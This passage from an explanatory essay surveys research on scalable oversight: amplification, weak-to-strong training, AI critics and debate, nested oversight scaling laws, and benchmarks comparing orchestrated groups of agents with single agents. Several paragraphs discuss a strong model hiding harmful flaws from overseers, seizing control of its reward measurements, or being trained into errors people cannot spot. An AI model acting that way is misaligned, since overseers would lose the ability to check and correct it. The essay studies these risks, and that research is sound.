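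If the weak model scores 60 and the strong model scores 90 when trained on correct labels, a strong model that scores 75 when trained on the weak model's labels has recovered half the gap. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, strong models usually recovered only about 10 per cent.

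These students already had most of the ability they needed, and the weak labels mainly indicated which task to do. Burns and colleagues didn't divide any work. Where their method succeeds, a developer may not need a tree of helpers. Its poor result on people's preferences therefore matters more for amplification, since judging open-ended answers is the sort of task for which Christiano and colleagues wanted a better overseer.

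AI critics are one way to improve the overseer. In his 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike described an OpenAI experiment in which people judged programs without running them or writing tests. People who saw comments from a model trained to find bugs did better on average, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found clearer gains with AI judges. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, the same kind of model criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its answer and no model criticised it. The researchers knew the correct answers but didn't show them to the judge.

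| Strong model / judge | Task | Solved alone: strong / judge | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4, not significant |
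| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2, not significant |

The judge's score gives equal weight to its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge often just summarised what the critic said. In the transcripts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, and in 16 to 31 per cent when it had one.

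Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers, which is valuable in training because a judge that accepts them would reward the model for mistakes. Further argument after the first round of criticism added almost nothing. But Elasky and colleagues measured only the quality of the judgements and didn't train a model on them. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. When a critic helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own, so this kind of oversight is probably about as good as the strong model that supplies the criticism.

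### A contest instead of an ideal tree

If HCH is the standard for oversight, a tree of limited people has to understand whatever the strong model understands. Christiano later pointed out that Leike's approach to oversight, then under way at OpenAI, doesn't need HCH to be that capable. It depends on the balance between attack and defence when teams of weak agents face a strong one. For software, it depends on whether a strong model could hide a harmful flaw from a motivated person who has AI helpers trained to find flaws.

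This is a more modest requirement than collective understanding. People without calculus may be unable to write a good relativity textbook but still catch a contradiction between two chapters. If ten critics each have an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing a flaw, at least one will notice it 89 per cent of the time. But if each critic also objects wrongly to 5 per cent of sound answers, at least one will object wrongly to 40 per cent of them, so somebody has to be able to check the objections. Oversight by contest also still needs enough collective understanding to recognise flaws, because if a flaw is visible only to someone who connects two distant facts, as with the tunnel and the shopping street in the transit example, critics who each see only one of those facts will never find it.

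A team of critics does much better if it can run a program and see what happens. Christiano was wary of relying on this as models become stronger, because a model rewarded for outcomes may gain by seizing control of the measurements. Judging a proposal before anyone acts on it avoids that danger, but the overseers may then miss consequences that only the model can foresee. He also doubted that either debate or amplification would work indefinitely without major conceptual progress, partly because a strong model might give an argument so long and tangled that nobody could find the faulty step. He saw little sign that this was a practical problem yet.

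Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured such contests with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. In an even contest, a 400-point advantage gives the stronger side odds of ten to one. They also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. Let Δ be the difference in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and a the overseer's advantage when both sides are equally able. If general ability improves both sides' skill at the same rate, the formula of Engels and colleagues for the chance that all n steps succeed becomes

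[1 + 10^((Δ/n − a)/400)]⁻ⁿ.

| Ability gap and overseer's advantage | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap 400, no advantage | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| Gap 400, advantage 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| Gap 800, advantage 400 | 9% | 25% | 33% |

Adding steps helps only if the contest favours the overseer. In an even contest, every extra step is another chance to fail. The formula also assumes that a model which passes its check can be trusted to oversee the next one.

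In the actual contests, debate favoured the overseer most. More capable models were better at judging debates but not much better at misleading a judge. With a gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight had a 51.7 per cent chance of success in debate and less than 15 per cent in each of three other games. These chances fell as the gap grew. A favourable contest may therefore make oversight possible where HCH would fail, but oversight in these games still had a large chance of failure.

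### Orchestrators with an answer key

Developers now train orchestrators too, and the best-known results can look like limited overseers directing much stronger workers. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the Conductor, to direct much larger ones, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The Conductor reads a question and writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step specifies a worker, an instruction, and which earlier answers that worker may see. The last worker's output is the final answer.

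The Conductor's reward depended on known solutions. A plan that a program couldn't read earned 0, a readable plan with a wrong final answer earned 0.5, and a plan that produced the right answer earned 1. Training used 960 problems in mathematics, programming and general reasoning. On seven tests, the Conductor averaged 77.3 per cent, against 74.8 for GPT-5, its best worker. A version with 3 billion parameters learned to choose the same workers but wrote poorer instructions for them.

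The Conductor can also name itself as a worker. It then receives its earlier plan and the last worker's answer, and either accepts the answer or writes another plan. Nielsen and colleagues found that this raised its score from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent on 148 programming problems, a difference of about three problems, and by one percentage point on a science test. It made no difference on a mathematics test. The second plan is usually a chance to correct the first, unlike a call in HCH, where a copy answers a smaller question.

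Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, came closer to HCH by training one model to fill every position in a tree. Any copy can delegate to further copies, and every copy receives its own reward:

reward = own success + λ × (share of its subagents that succeed).

With λ = 0.4, a copy that succeeds while half its subagents fail earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. The second term encourages the model to hand out tasks that its copies can complete. It uses the share of subagents that succeed because a count would reward the model for creating unnecessary ones. After training on medium-depth problems in a crafting game, the model could solve much deeper ones, using trees of up to ten levels.

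This is a form of learning from divided work, and the trained model becomes the worker in later trees. But Gandhi and colleagues did not test whether a limited overseer could provide the whole training signal. The crafting game used exact checks to determine success. For questions about long documents, GPT-5-mini judged the subagents' work, but the top copy's reward still came from the correct answer.

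Other trained orchestrators also depend on an external objective. *E3-Orch* (2026) rewards an orchestrator for task performance, low cost and complete plans, and leaves its workers unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes Puppeteer, which uses the team's final result to learn which worker should act next. Because Puppeteer's workers don't learn, their existing skills limit how far it can improve. Christiano and colleagues designed amplification to work without the external objective that all these systems have.

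### Whether a limited person could supervise an orchestrator

The Conductor is a small model that can direct GPT-5, but it doesn't supervise its workers the way a limited person would need to supervise a strong orchestrator. In its basic form, it writes the whole plan before any worker has answered, and it never judges whether the final answer is right, which was checked against an answer key during training. A person deciding between two transit designs has no answer key and would have to judge the recommendation itself.

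An orchestrator's high score on a test with known answers shows that it often produces correct answers, but not that a person could pick out the incorrect ones. Training can make incorrect answers harder to spot. In another experiment from Leike's talk, OpenAI trained a model to solve school mathematics problems and gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When OpenAI trained the model only for correct answers, people became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. When OpenAI also trained it to write solutions that a small checking model would accept, and trained a second model to write wrong solutions that the checker would accept, people became more accurate and faster. However, the first model then solved fewer problems than it could have.

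Someone who reads only an orchestrator's final report is also in a weak position to judge it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares a user deciding whether to accept one model's answer to a judge in the "consultancy" condition of debate experiments, who hears a single adviser argue for an answer. When advisers had to defend a wrong answer half the time, judges made more mistakes with one adviser than with two opposing ones, often because the single adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. The paper proposes accepting an answer only on the basis of specific checks, each with a known limit on how often it passes a false claim.

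Divided work could make such checks easier. Wu and colleagues noted that a person can trace a suspicious detail in a book summary down the tree to the original passage. An orchestrator's subagent reports might help in the same way, if each is small enough to check and the system keeps the evidence behind it. They would help less with omissions, because if a report leaves out the open shopping street, the reader has no suspicious detail to trace.

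A direct test could use planted errors, which Leike recommends for tasks without known answers. Experimenters could take an orchestrator's comparison of two transit designs, change one construction cost or remove one benefit, and give people an hour to choose between the original and the altered version. Some people would see only the final reports, others would also see the subagents' reports, and a third group would have both sets of reports and a critic. If the additional material helped, the experimenters could train a model on people's judgements and score it against expert assessments held out of training. An orchestrator with mediocre scores might do better on this test than one with excellent scores if its mistakes were easier to find.

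## Experiments comparing strong copies with a single agent

Most published tests of groups of language models use copies that could each attempt the whole task. Such tests can show whether coordinated copies beat one copy, but only with the right baseline. If four copies get 500 tokens each, an equal-budget comparison sets them against one copy with 2,000 tokens. For amplification, they only have to beat one copy with 500 tokens. Researchers usually report the equal-budget comparison, and readers often treat it as a comparison with the 500-token copy.

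### Choosing what to match

An equal-budget comparison can match tokens, money, calls or turns, and a group that uses little of one may use a lot of another. Researchers also have to decide which group to match. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of agents that work out value-added tax, describes a procedure in which the researchers choose one group as the reference before seeing the main results. They then use separate practice cases to adjust the single agent's limit until its token use is within 10 per cent of the group's. Choosing in advance matters because the best-scoring of many groups has often done well partly by luck.

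An agent may not use all the tokens it is allowed. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to test whether orchestration helped GPT-5.5 on data-analysis tasks only because it used more calls. A program rejected the single agent's answers until it had made as many calls as the orchestrated version. The agent typically took one action and then repeated its answer until the program accepted it, so matching the number of calls did not match the amount of useful work. On one set of tasks, 5 per cent of these single-agent runs used the web, compared with 98 per cent of the orchestrated ones.

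### Six budgets and five kinds of group

Tran and Kiela tested their argument for single agents on two sets of questions that require several facts in a row, FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue. A four-step question might ask for the mayor of the city where the author of a certain novel went to university. They used Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered alone and in five kinds of group:

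- Sequential: a planner divides the question into steps, a worker does each step in turn, and an aggregator gives the answer.
- Parallel subtasks: workers answer separate parts of the question at the same time.
- Parallel roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all receive the whole question.
- Debate: two copies answer and then criticise each other.
- Ensemble: several copies answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

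The workers in a group shared a limit on thinking tokens, which did not count prompts or final answers. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across the four models and both sets of questions.

| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
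| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent has the best average at every budget except the lowest, 100 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. Much of the groups' lead at that budget comes from Gemini, which does not keep strictly to the limit. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8 per cent alone, with 84 reported thinking tokens, and 65.4 per cent in the sequential group, with 281. DeepSeek kept to the limit, and its parallel roles still beat the single agent on FRAMES by 42.7 to 36.5 per cent.

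Gemini 2.5 Pro is also the main exception at higher budgets. On MuSiQue, debate beat the standard single agent at all six token limits, for example by 47.0 to 41.9 per cent at 5,000 tokens. The reported number of thinking tokens was about three times as high for debate. When Tran and Kiela asked the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering, it reached 45.5 per cent, which closed most of the gap. Small differences in these results deserve little weight, since a few of the published 95 per cent confidence intervals don't contain their own scores.

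Some groups lost to a single agent even though they used more computation. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, Qwen alone used an average of 1,462 per MuSiQue question and answered 27.1 per cent correctly. The ensemble used 6,230, about four times as many, and answered 24.5 per cent correctly.

For amplification, the important comparison is between the group and one of its members, and it can be made with the same data. When four parallel roles share a limit of 2,000 tokens, each gets 500. The group averaged 39.8 per cent, against 39.0 for one agent with 500 tokens and 42.1 for one with 2,000. It did better than the 500-token agent on FRAMES with all four models, but worse on MuSiQue with three of them. So this group was a poor use of 2,000 tokens, and whether it did better than one of its members depended on the questions.

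A better judge could have improved the copies' results. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1,175 MuSiQue questions both as a single agent and as a sequential group of copies, with a limit of 1,000 tokens. Both systems were right on 265 questions, only the single agent on 124, and only the group on 72. A judge that always picked the correct answer when either system had it would have scored 39 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the single agent. The group considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent, but often drifted from the question.

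### Damaged reasoning

Tran and Kiela's theorem assumes that a single agent uses its whole context perfectly, so they also tested what happens when it can't. They damaged Qwen's written reasoning and asked for an answer based on the damaged text. When a program replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still beat the sequential group, by 24.3 to 21.7 per cent. At 70 per cent, the group won by 22.5 to 20.0. Masking 70 per cent of the words also put the group slightly ahead, but deleting that many words or adding 30 irrelevant sentences did not.

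The group's score hardly changed from the 22.9 per cent it had reached with undamaged reasoning. One likely reason is that its workers passed on short written results, which the program left intact, whereas the single agent had no such record. The experiment may therefore be better evidence about saving intermediate results than about long documents. It also covers only one model, one kind of group and one budget.

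### Which kinds of work benefit

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of longer tasks in which agents use tools. Each model worked in five setups: alone, as three separate agents whose answers a program joined together, as an orchestrator with three subagents, as three peers who debated, and as a hybrid with an orchestrator and contact between peers.

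| Tasks | One agent | Orchestrator and subagents | Best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (orchestrator) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (peers) |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (peers) |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (separate agents) |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

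Financial questions are easy to divide among subagents. One can read company filings while another follows the news and a third studies operations. In the Minecraft tasks, though, each move depends on the one before. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a stone wall, move the stone into place and craft the wall. The orchestrator had one subagent look up the recipe, another craft the wall and a third check an inventory that all of them could already see.

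A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average, an orchestrated group 27.7 and a hybrid 44.3. Kim and colleagues say they matched the systems' total reasoning tokens, but their efficiency figures conflict with this. They report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 21.5 for orchestrated groups, although the two had almost the same success rate (46.6 and 46.3 per cent), which implies that the groups used about three times as many tokens. The gain on financial questions is therefore good evidence that coordinated copies can beat one copy, but weaker evidence that they can do so using the same number of tokens.

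Groups that checked their members' work made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors on average, and 31.4 per cent fewer on financial questions. Separate agents made 4.6 per cent more errors than a single agent. Kim and colleagues also report that separate agents "amplify" errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times with an orchestrator. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not error rates. Separate agents failed 63.0 per cent of tasks and single agents 53.4 per cent, so separate agents failed only 1.18 times as often.

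Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. If so, the stronger a model becomes, the less amplification could add on tasks it already does fairly well. Their statistical support for this conclusion is weaker than they suggest. In their strictest test, systems still score higher where a single agent scores higher, as expected, but the reduction in the benefit of extra agents at high single-agent scores is not statistically significant (p = 0.105).

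They also ran three newer models on 100 web research questions. The best of four groups beat the single agent by 48 to 45 per cent with GPT-5.2, 50 to 36 with Gemini 3 Pro, and 48 to 34 with Gemini 3 Flash. Choosing the best group after seeing the results favours the groups, and the three-point gain with GPT-5.2 could easily be luck, but the two Gemini gains are large.

### A weak coordinator of strong workers

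In the late rounds of iterated amplification, a person coordinates copies of a model stronger than the person. Kim and colleagues' experiments with mixed groups come closest to this arrangement. On web research questions, they paired a strong and a weak model from each company and tried each as the orchestrator.

| Strong and weak model | Strong orchestrator, weak subagents | Weak orchestrator, strong subagents | All strong |
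|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% | 43% or 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% | 37% |

With all three companies' models, strong subagents mattered more than a strong orchestrator. The differences are only two to five points, and with about 100 questions, none would be convincing alone. The last column is also uncertain for Claude, because the paper gives two different scores for the all-strong group. Depending on which score is right, replacing the strong orchestrator with a weak one either lowered Claude's score by one point or raised it by ten. With the other two companies' models, the same change lowered the score by 13 or 14 points.

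This is mildly encouraging for amplification, because a weak orchestrator did not completely waste the strong workers' ability. But the orchestrator's ability still mattered a great deal in two of the three cases. Amplification also needs a group with a weak orchestrator to outperform a single strong worker, and comparing mixed groups with each other can't show that. A small model is also a poor substitute for a person, who may be slow and ignorant of the subject but much better than GPT-5 nano at noticing that an answer doesn't address the question.

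Other evidence suggests that delegating is a separate skill. In *The Harness Effect* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own orchestration software, delegation scored 0.86 and 0.85 with the two strongest models and between 0.42 and 0.45 with the fast, cheap ones. Training can give a small model some of this skill, as it did for the Conductor, but that training used problems with known answers.

### Five attempts and a vote

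In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six systems that design a group of agents automatically. Some design a new group for every question, while others search in advance for one that does well on practice questions. They compared these systems with the much simpler method of asking the same model each question five times and taking its most common answer. The table shows the results for GPT-5, including the total cost of each test.

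| Task | One attempt | Five attempts and a vote | Best automated group | Cost of vote / group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 87.1% | 87.4% | 87.0% | $46 / $39 |
| Very hard mathematics | 29.9% | 33.9% | 38.2% | $116 / $1,288 |
| Software repairs | 43.9% | 57.1% | 56.0% | $286 / $227 |
| Research in fixed documents | 83.3% | 83.9% | 81.6% | $67 / $126 |
| Share-price problems | 48.5% | 57.0% | 63.0% | $478 / $910 |

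Voting beat every automated group on three of the five tasks. Most of the other groups did worse than those in the table, often at several times the price. Some groups were good value on some tasks, though. On the mathematics questions, a trained orchestrator called MAS-Orchestra scored 37.6 per cent for $147, only $31 more than voting cost. On the science questions with Gemini 2.5 Pro, DyLAN scored 87.3 per cent against 83.1 per cent for voting and cost less, though this was a single run. Jwalapuram and colleagues' conclusion that automated groups "consistently underperform" is therefore slightly too strong. They also used the best score they had observed for voting, which may favour voting in the comparison.

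Many of the automated groups did not divide the work. Half of the 14 final designs from a system called AFlow ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. In DyLAN, GPT-5's agents all agreed immediately in over 90 per cent of cases. On the science questions, giving them all the same general role worked about as well as making them specialists.

Jwalapuram and colleagues count voting as a single-agent method, but for amplification, five calls and a rule for combining them are already a small group. With GPT-5, voting beat one attempt on all five tasks, by 13 points on software repairs and by less than a point on the science questions and the document research. The study therefore supports the claim that coordinated copies beat one copy, even though it seems to count against groups. It supports only the simplest form of that claim, since every copy attempted the whole task rather than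 a part of it.

### An expert's plan

The share-price problems were designed to suit a group. Each contains a month of prices for several companies and a list of trades by up to six investors. The solver has to find the dates on which each investor could have reached a target profit or loss by completing one last trade, and then identify the investor with the earliest or latest such date. The calculations for one investor don't depend on those for another.

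Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote a plan for these problems themselves. One model call extracts the investors' names, the target and the rule for choosing a winner. For each investor, further calls find the relevant trades and prices, and others calculate the profit and the price needed. An ordinary Python program starts these calls, passes the results between them and compares the investors. GPT-5 scored 96.5 per cent with this plan, compared with 57.0 per cent with voting, and cost 16 per cent more. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120B, improved from 26.1 to 36.1 per cent. GPT-4o stayed at about 22 per cent because it kept making mistakes in the individual calculations.

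In this experiment, people got several copies to do much better than one, as amplification requires. But the experts wrote one plan for 588 versions of the same problem, whereas the human coordinator in amplification has to divide each new question without knowing how to solve it. The plan also gave the group a program that handled the coordination and the final comparison without error. Testing a single GPT-5 agent with a similar program would show how much of the gain came from dividing the work. Shorter contexts may also explain part of the gain, but the paper is unclear about how long the problems were. The average is about 4,300 tokens in a table, while the description of the plan mentions more than 50,000.

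### Results from late 2026

Results with more recent models also depend on the task. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) compares single agents with several kinds of group on four benchmarks, using GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. General-purpose groups did worse than one agent on command-line tasks and on building whole software projects, where the steps depend closely on one another. A system that divides work more selectively roughly matched the single agent on those tasks and had the best scores on the other two benchmarks, one of which tests long research reports.

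In one comparison in *SwarmBench* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 worked alone, revising its answer until it had spent as many dollars as an orchestrated group of copies. The extra spending improved its results on most of the four tasks, but the group still did better on three. Higher spending therefore does not explain the group's whole advantage on those three tasks, although having a single agent keep revising one answer in one context may be a weak way to spend the money.

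In November 2026, *Singularity-Bench* (2026) reported a test with two of the strongest models available. Each had to build a server for running a language model and was scored on the income the server would earn per hour of use on one graphics processor. Neither used subagents when allowed to. When they had to assign at least five tasks to subagents, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from $7.31 to $10.32, but GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09. Comparing one run with another can't separate the effect of delegation from luck in the choice of design, but it does show that even very capable models can divide a task badly.

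### Losses at equal budgets, wins at larger ones

Results like Tran and Kiela's, in which a group of agents does worse than a single agent with the same budget, don't show that amplification can't work, because the developer pays for the inefficient group only while producing training data. The loss does matter commercially, because a rival that trains on the answers of one agent thinking for longer may improve its model faster.

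Losses to a single ordinary attempt are more serious. *PACE* pools 358 such comparisons, in which the groups scored 3.2 percentage points lower on average and won only 37 per cent of the time. One study supplied half of the comparisons, and the average loss falls to one point when every study has equal weight. A typical published group therefore does not improve on one copy, even when it can use more compute. This would refute the claim that every kind of coordination helps, but amplification needs only one kind that works for the questions at hand, and voting, the expert's plan and the financial analysts show that some kinds do. Anyone who wants to amplify a model therefore has to find a good way to divide each type of question and check that it helps.

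The opposite mistake is to treat a group's win at a larger budget as evidence that groups can do what no member understands, since extra computation alone can produce large gains. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), raising the limit from $1 to $50 per task improved Claude Fable 5's score by 43.4 percentage points. Under one orchestration system, the model delegated in 89 per cent of its runs, but the system changed its score by less than a point. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the gain from its multi-agent research system to extra tokens.

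Even if copies beat a single agent at equal cost, that would not show that they can solve problems the single agent can't. GPT-5 could solve many of the share-price problems alone, so the plan made its copies more reliable at something they could already do. Fresh contexts can also improve reliability, as in Anchan and Sen's ledger test.

A stricter experiment could use problems that one copy fails in many separate attempts, even when it can use as much computation as the whole group and clear its context at any time. If a group with the same tools and no expert plan then solved them, extra computation and fresh contexts would be poor explanations for its success. The researchers would still have to check whether each copy had failed because it lacked a concept or only because it made occasional mistakes.

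## What orchestrators in use show

Outside of experiments, developers publish their orchestrators' instructions and benchmark scores, along with accounts of finished projects. This material shows how current systems divide work and why.

### Rules against delegating

*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* reproduces the instructions that models received in the October 2026 versions of Claude Code and Codex. Both sets discourage delegation. OpenAI tells Codex not to start a subagent unless the user or a project's own instructions explicitly ask for one, and a request for thoroughness doesn't count. Anthropic leaves the choice to Claude but advises "When in doubt, don't spawn" and warns it of the drawbacks. A fresh subagent knows only what the orchestrator writes in its prompt, the orchestrator sees only the summary that comes back, and neither can tell what the other missed.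 A subagent that receives the orchestrator's hypothesis also tends to confirm it.

When Codex is allowed to delegate, OpenAI recommends giving subagents tasks that are easy enough for them and can run in parallel with other work. The main agent should keep any task that is too difficult to delegate well. In HCH, by contrast, the person at the top has to delegate the hard parts.

Anthropic also tells Claude that if it can't write a clear brief for a subagent, it doesn't understand the task well enough to delegate it. This is sensible advice for a strong model, but in Christiano's example of the relativity textbook, nobody understands relativity well enough to brief an author on a chapter, so the work could hardly start under this rule.

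### Small groups and shallow trees

Orchestrators in use usually run small groups of subagents. Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026), in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, typically ran three to five at once. Claude Code has a tool for running scripts that can start dozens of subagents, but Claude may use it only if the user has opted in, and the default guideline is fewer than ten.

| System | Subagents | What a subagent starts with | Model |
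|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude decides | The orchestrator's prompt, or the whole conversation for a fork | Usually the orchestrator's |
| Codex | Only on request | The orchestrator's prompt, or a copy of the conversation | Usually the orchestrator's |
| *AOrchestra* | One at a time | An instruction and selected context | The orchestrator chooses for each piece |
| Tensor network project | Three to five at once | Instructions, notes and files | Expensive models for proofs, mostly cheaper ones for searching and tidying |

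Many subagents can't delegate further. Claude Code's "Explore" subagent can search files but can't edit them or start other agents. In the tensor network project, only the orchestrator had the tool for delegating.

A single subagent run can last about as long as a session in Ought's thought experiment, though a model reads far more than a person in the same time. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a programming session in which Claude Code ran four subagents at once. Three of them took about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes, and the fourth was still running when Garg stopped to examine the session.

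Ordinary tasks may also have little use for a wide tree. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* uses a model to label which earlier steps each step of a run depended on. In the longest benchmark runs, which had more than 100,000 tokens of context, the work formed a sequence of about 23 stages with an average of 2.7 independent steps at each stage, too few to keep a hundred assistants busy.

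### Four practical reasons and a different one

Speed is the most obvious reason to delegate. Garg's three subagents that finished took 12 minutes running in parallel and would have taken about 25 minutes one after another.

Garg came to think that a fresh context matters more, because the orchestrator then has to keep only a subagent's conclusions. In Garg's session, the orchestrator lost this benefit when it checked on its subagents, because the check copied tens of thousands of tokens of their raw work into its context. Two subagents had also studied the same part of the program separately, so Garg now keeps tasks together if they need the same understanding of the code. This advice comes from one incident, and Garg relied partly on the orchestrator's own account of what went wrong.

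Developers also delegate so that each subagent can have specialised instructions. Specialising them may affect how often a model delegates more than how often it succeeds. In MS-Eval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash delegated on 49 of 166 tasks when it had general-purpose subagents and on 118 when it had specialists. In both cases, its success rate on the tasks it delegated was close to a single agent's.

The fourth reason is cost. In the tensor network project, cheap models searched the library of existing results before an expensive model attempted a proof. Separate contexts can also save money because each step adds the cost of rereading the context. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* recalculated the cost of the longest benchmark runs as if each step had seen only the work it depended on, and the result was 30 per cent lower. But real subagents have to reread instructions and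 files, so they often cost more overall.

An orchestrator could still do all of this without subagents, but the work would be slower, more expensive or more error-prone, whereas a person in HCH can't do the task at all without the other copies.

### MS-Eval's results

Ding and colleagues built MS-Eval from 166 office tasks, such as managing courses, analysing company data and surveying research papers. For each task, they worked out when an orchestrator should delegate and to whom. They marked 89 tasks as needing subagents, about six per task on average and at most 34, but "needing" meant only that delegation should make the work more efficient. Their plans aimed to run as much as possible in parallel and to keep exploratory reading out of the main context.

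Eight models attempted every task both alone and as orchestrators with specialised subagents. The cost column, calculated from the published cost index, covers only tasks where the model delegated and succeeded.

| Model | Delegated when the plan called for it | Delegated when it did not | Change in success rate, in points | Cost (working alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 17% | +10.2 | 0.96 |
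| Qwen 3.8 Max | 84% | 60% | +10.2 | 1.60 |
| GLM-5.3 | 91% | 65% | +4.2 | 1.47 |
| MiniMax M3 | 20% | 9% | +3.6 | 1.66 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73% | 51% | +1.2 | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83% | 57% | 0.0 | 2.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61% | 30% | −4.2 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 94% | −21.7 | 2.65 |

Across the eight models, orchestration turned 130 failures into successes and 124 successes into failures. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 45 of the new failures. In one, a subagent assigned to analyse data stopped after a few steps and returned an incomplete summary. Other subagents then used the summary to create a spreadsheet and write emails without checking it. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the same task alone in 21 steps.

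Some of the gains did not come from using subagents. As an orchestrator, MiniMax M3 solved 26 tasks that it had failed alone, but it never delegated in 24 of them. Kimi K3 also solved 26 tasks it had failed alone, 13 of them without delegating. The orchestrator's longer instructions may have helped, or the models may have been lucky. Claude Sonnet 5's results suggest that luck matters, because on 14 tasks where it didn't delegate, its result changed seven times for the better and seven for the worse.

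Better decisions about when to delegate might not raise success rates either. Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash their own delegation plans, which it followed almost perfectly. On the tasks it delegated, it succeeded about as often as a single agent. On those it solved, it took about 13 per cent fewer sequential steps but cost 3.2 times as much.

One of Kimi K3's tasks looks more like HCH. Working alone, the model reached the 100-step limit and failed. With subagents reading different pages of course records in parallel, it finished in 67 steps, counting only the slowest subagent in each parallel group. The step limit stopped a single agent from finishing the task, much as the time limit stops a person in Ought's thought experiment. But running out of steps once doesn't prove that a task is too long for one agent. MiniMax M3 also hit the limit on a literature survey, but its orchestrator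 run finished the survey in 48 steps without using any subagents.

### Formalising a theorem about tensor networks

Between February and June 2026, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac had a group of agents write a computer-checked proof of the fundamental theorem of matrix-product states. These states describe a chain of quantum particles with one matrix for each condition a particle can be in. For three particles in conditions 3, 1 and 4, the corresponding coefficient is

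tr(A₃A₁A₄),

the sum of the diagonal entries of the product. Replacing every Aᵢ with Bᵢ = XAᵢX⁻¹ changes nothing, because each X⁻¹ cancels the next X and the two at the ends cancel inside the trace. The theorem establishes the converse: if two sets of matrices in a standard form give the same coefficients for chains of every length, such an X must exist.

The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Its core takes up about 62,000 lines of a 227,000-line library. Running the models cost $20,206 for the whole library, not counting separate automated reviewers. Orchestration accounted for 43 per cent of this and writing proofs for 37 per cent. An orchestrator call cost $40 on average, compared with $8 for a call to a proof writer, because the orchestrator had much more in its context.

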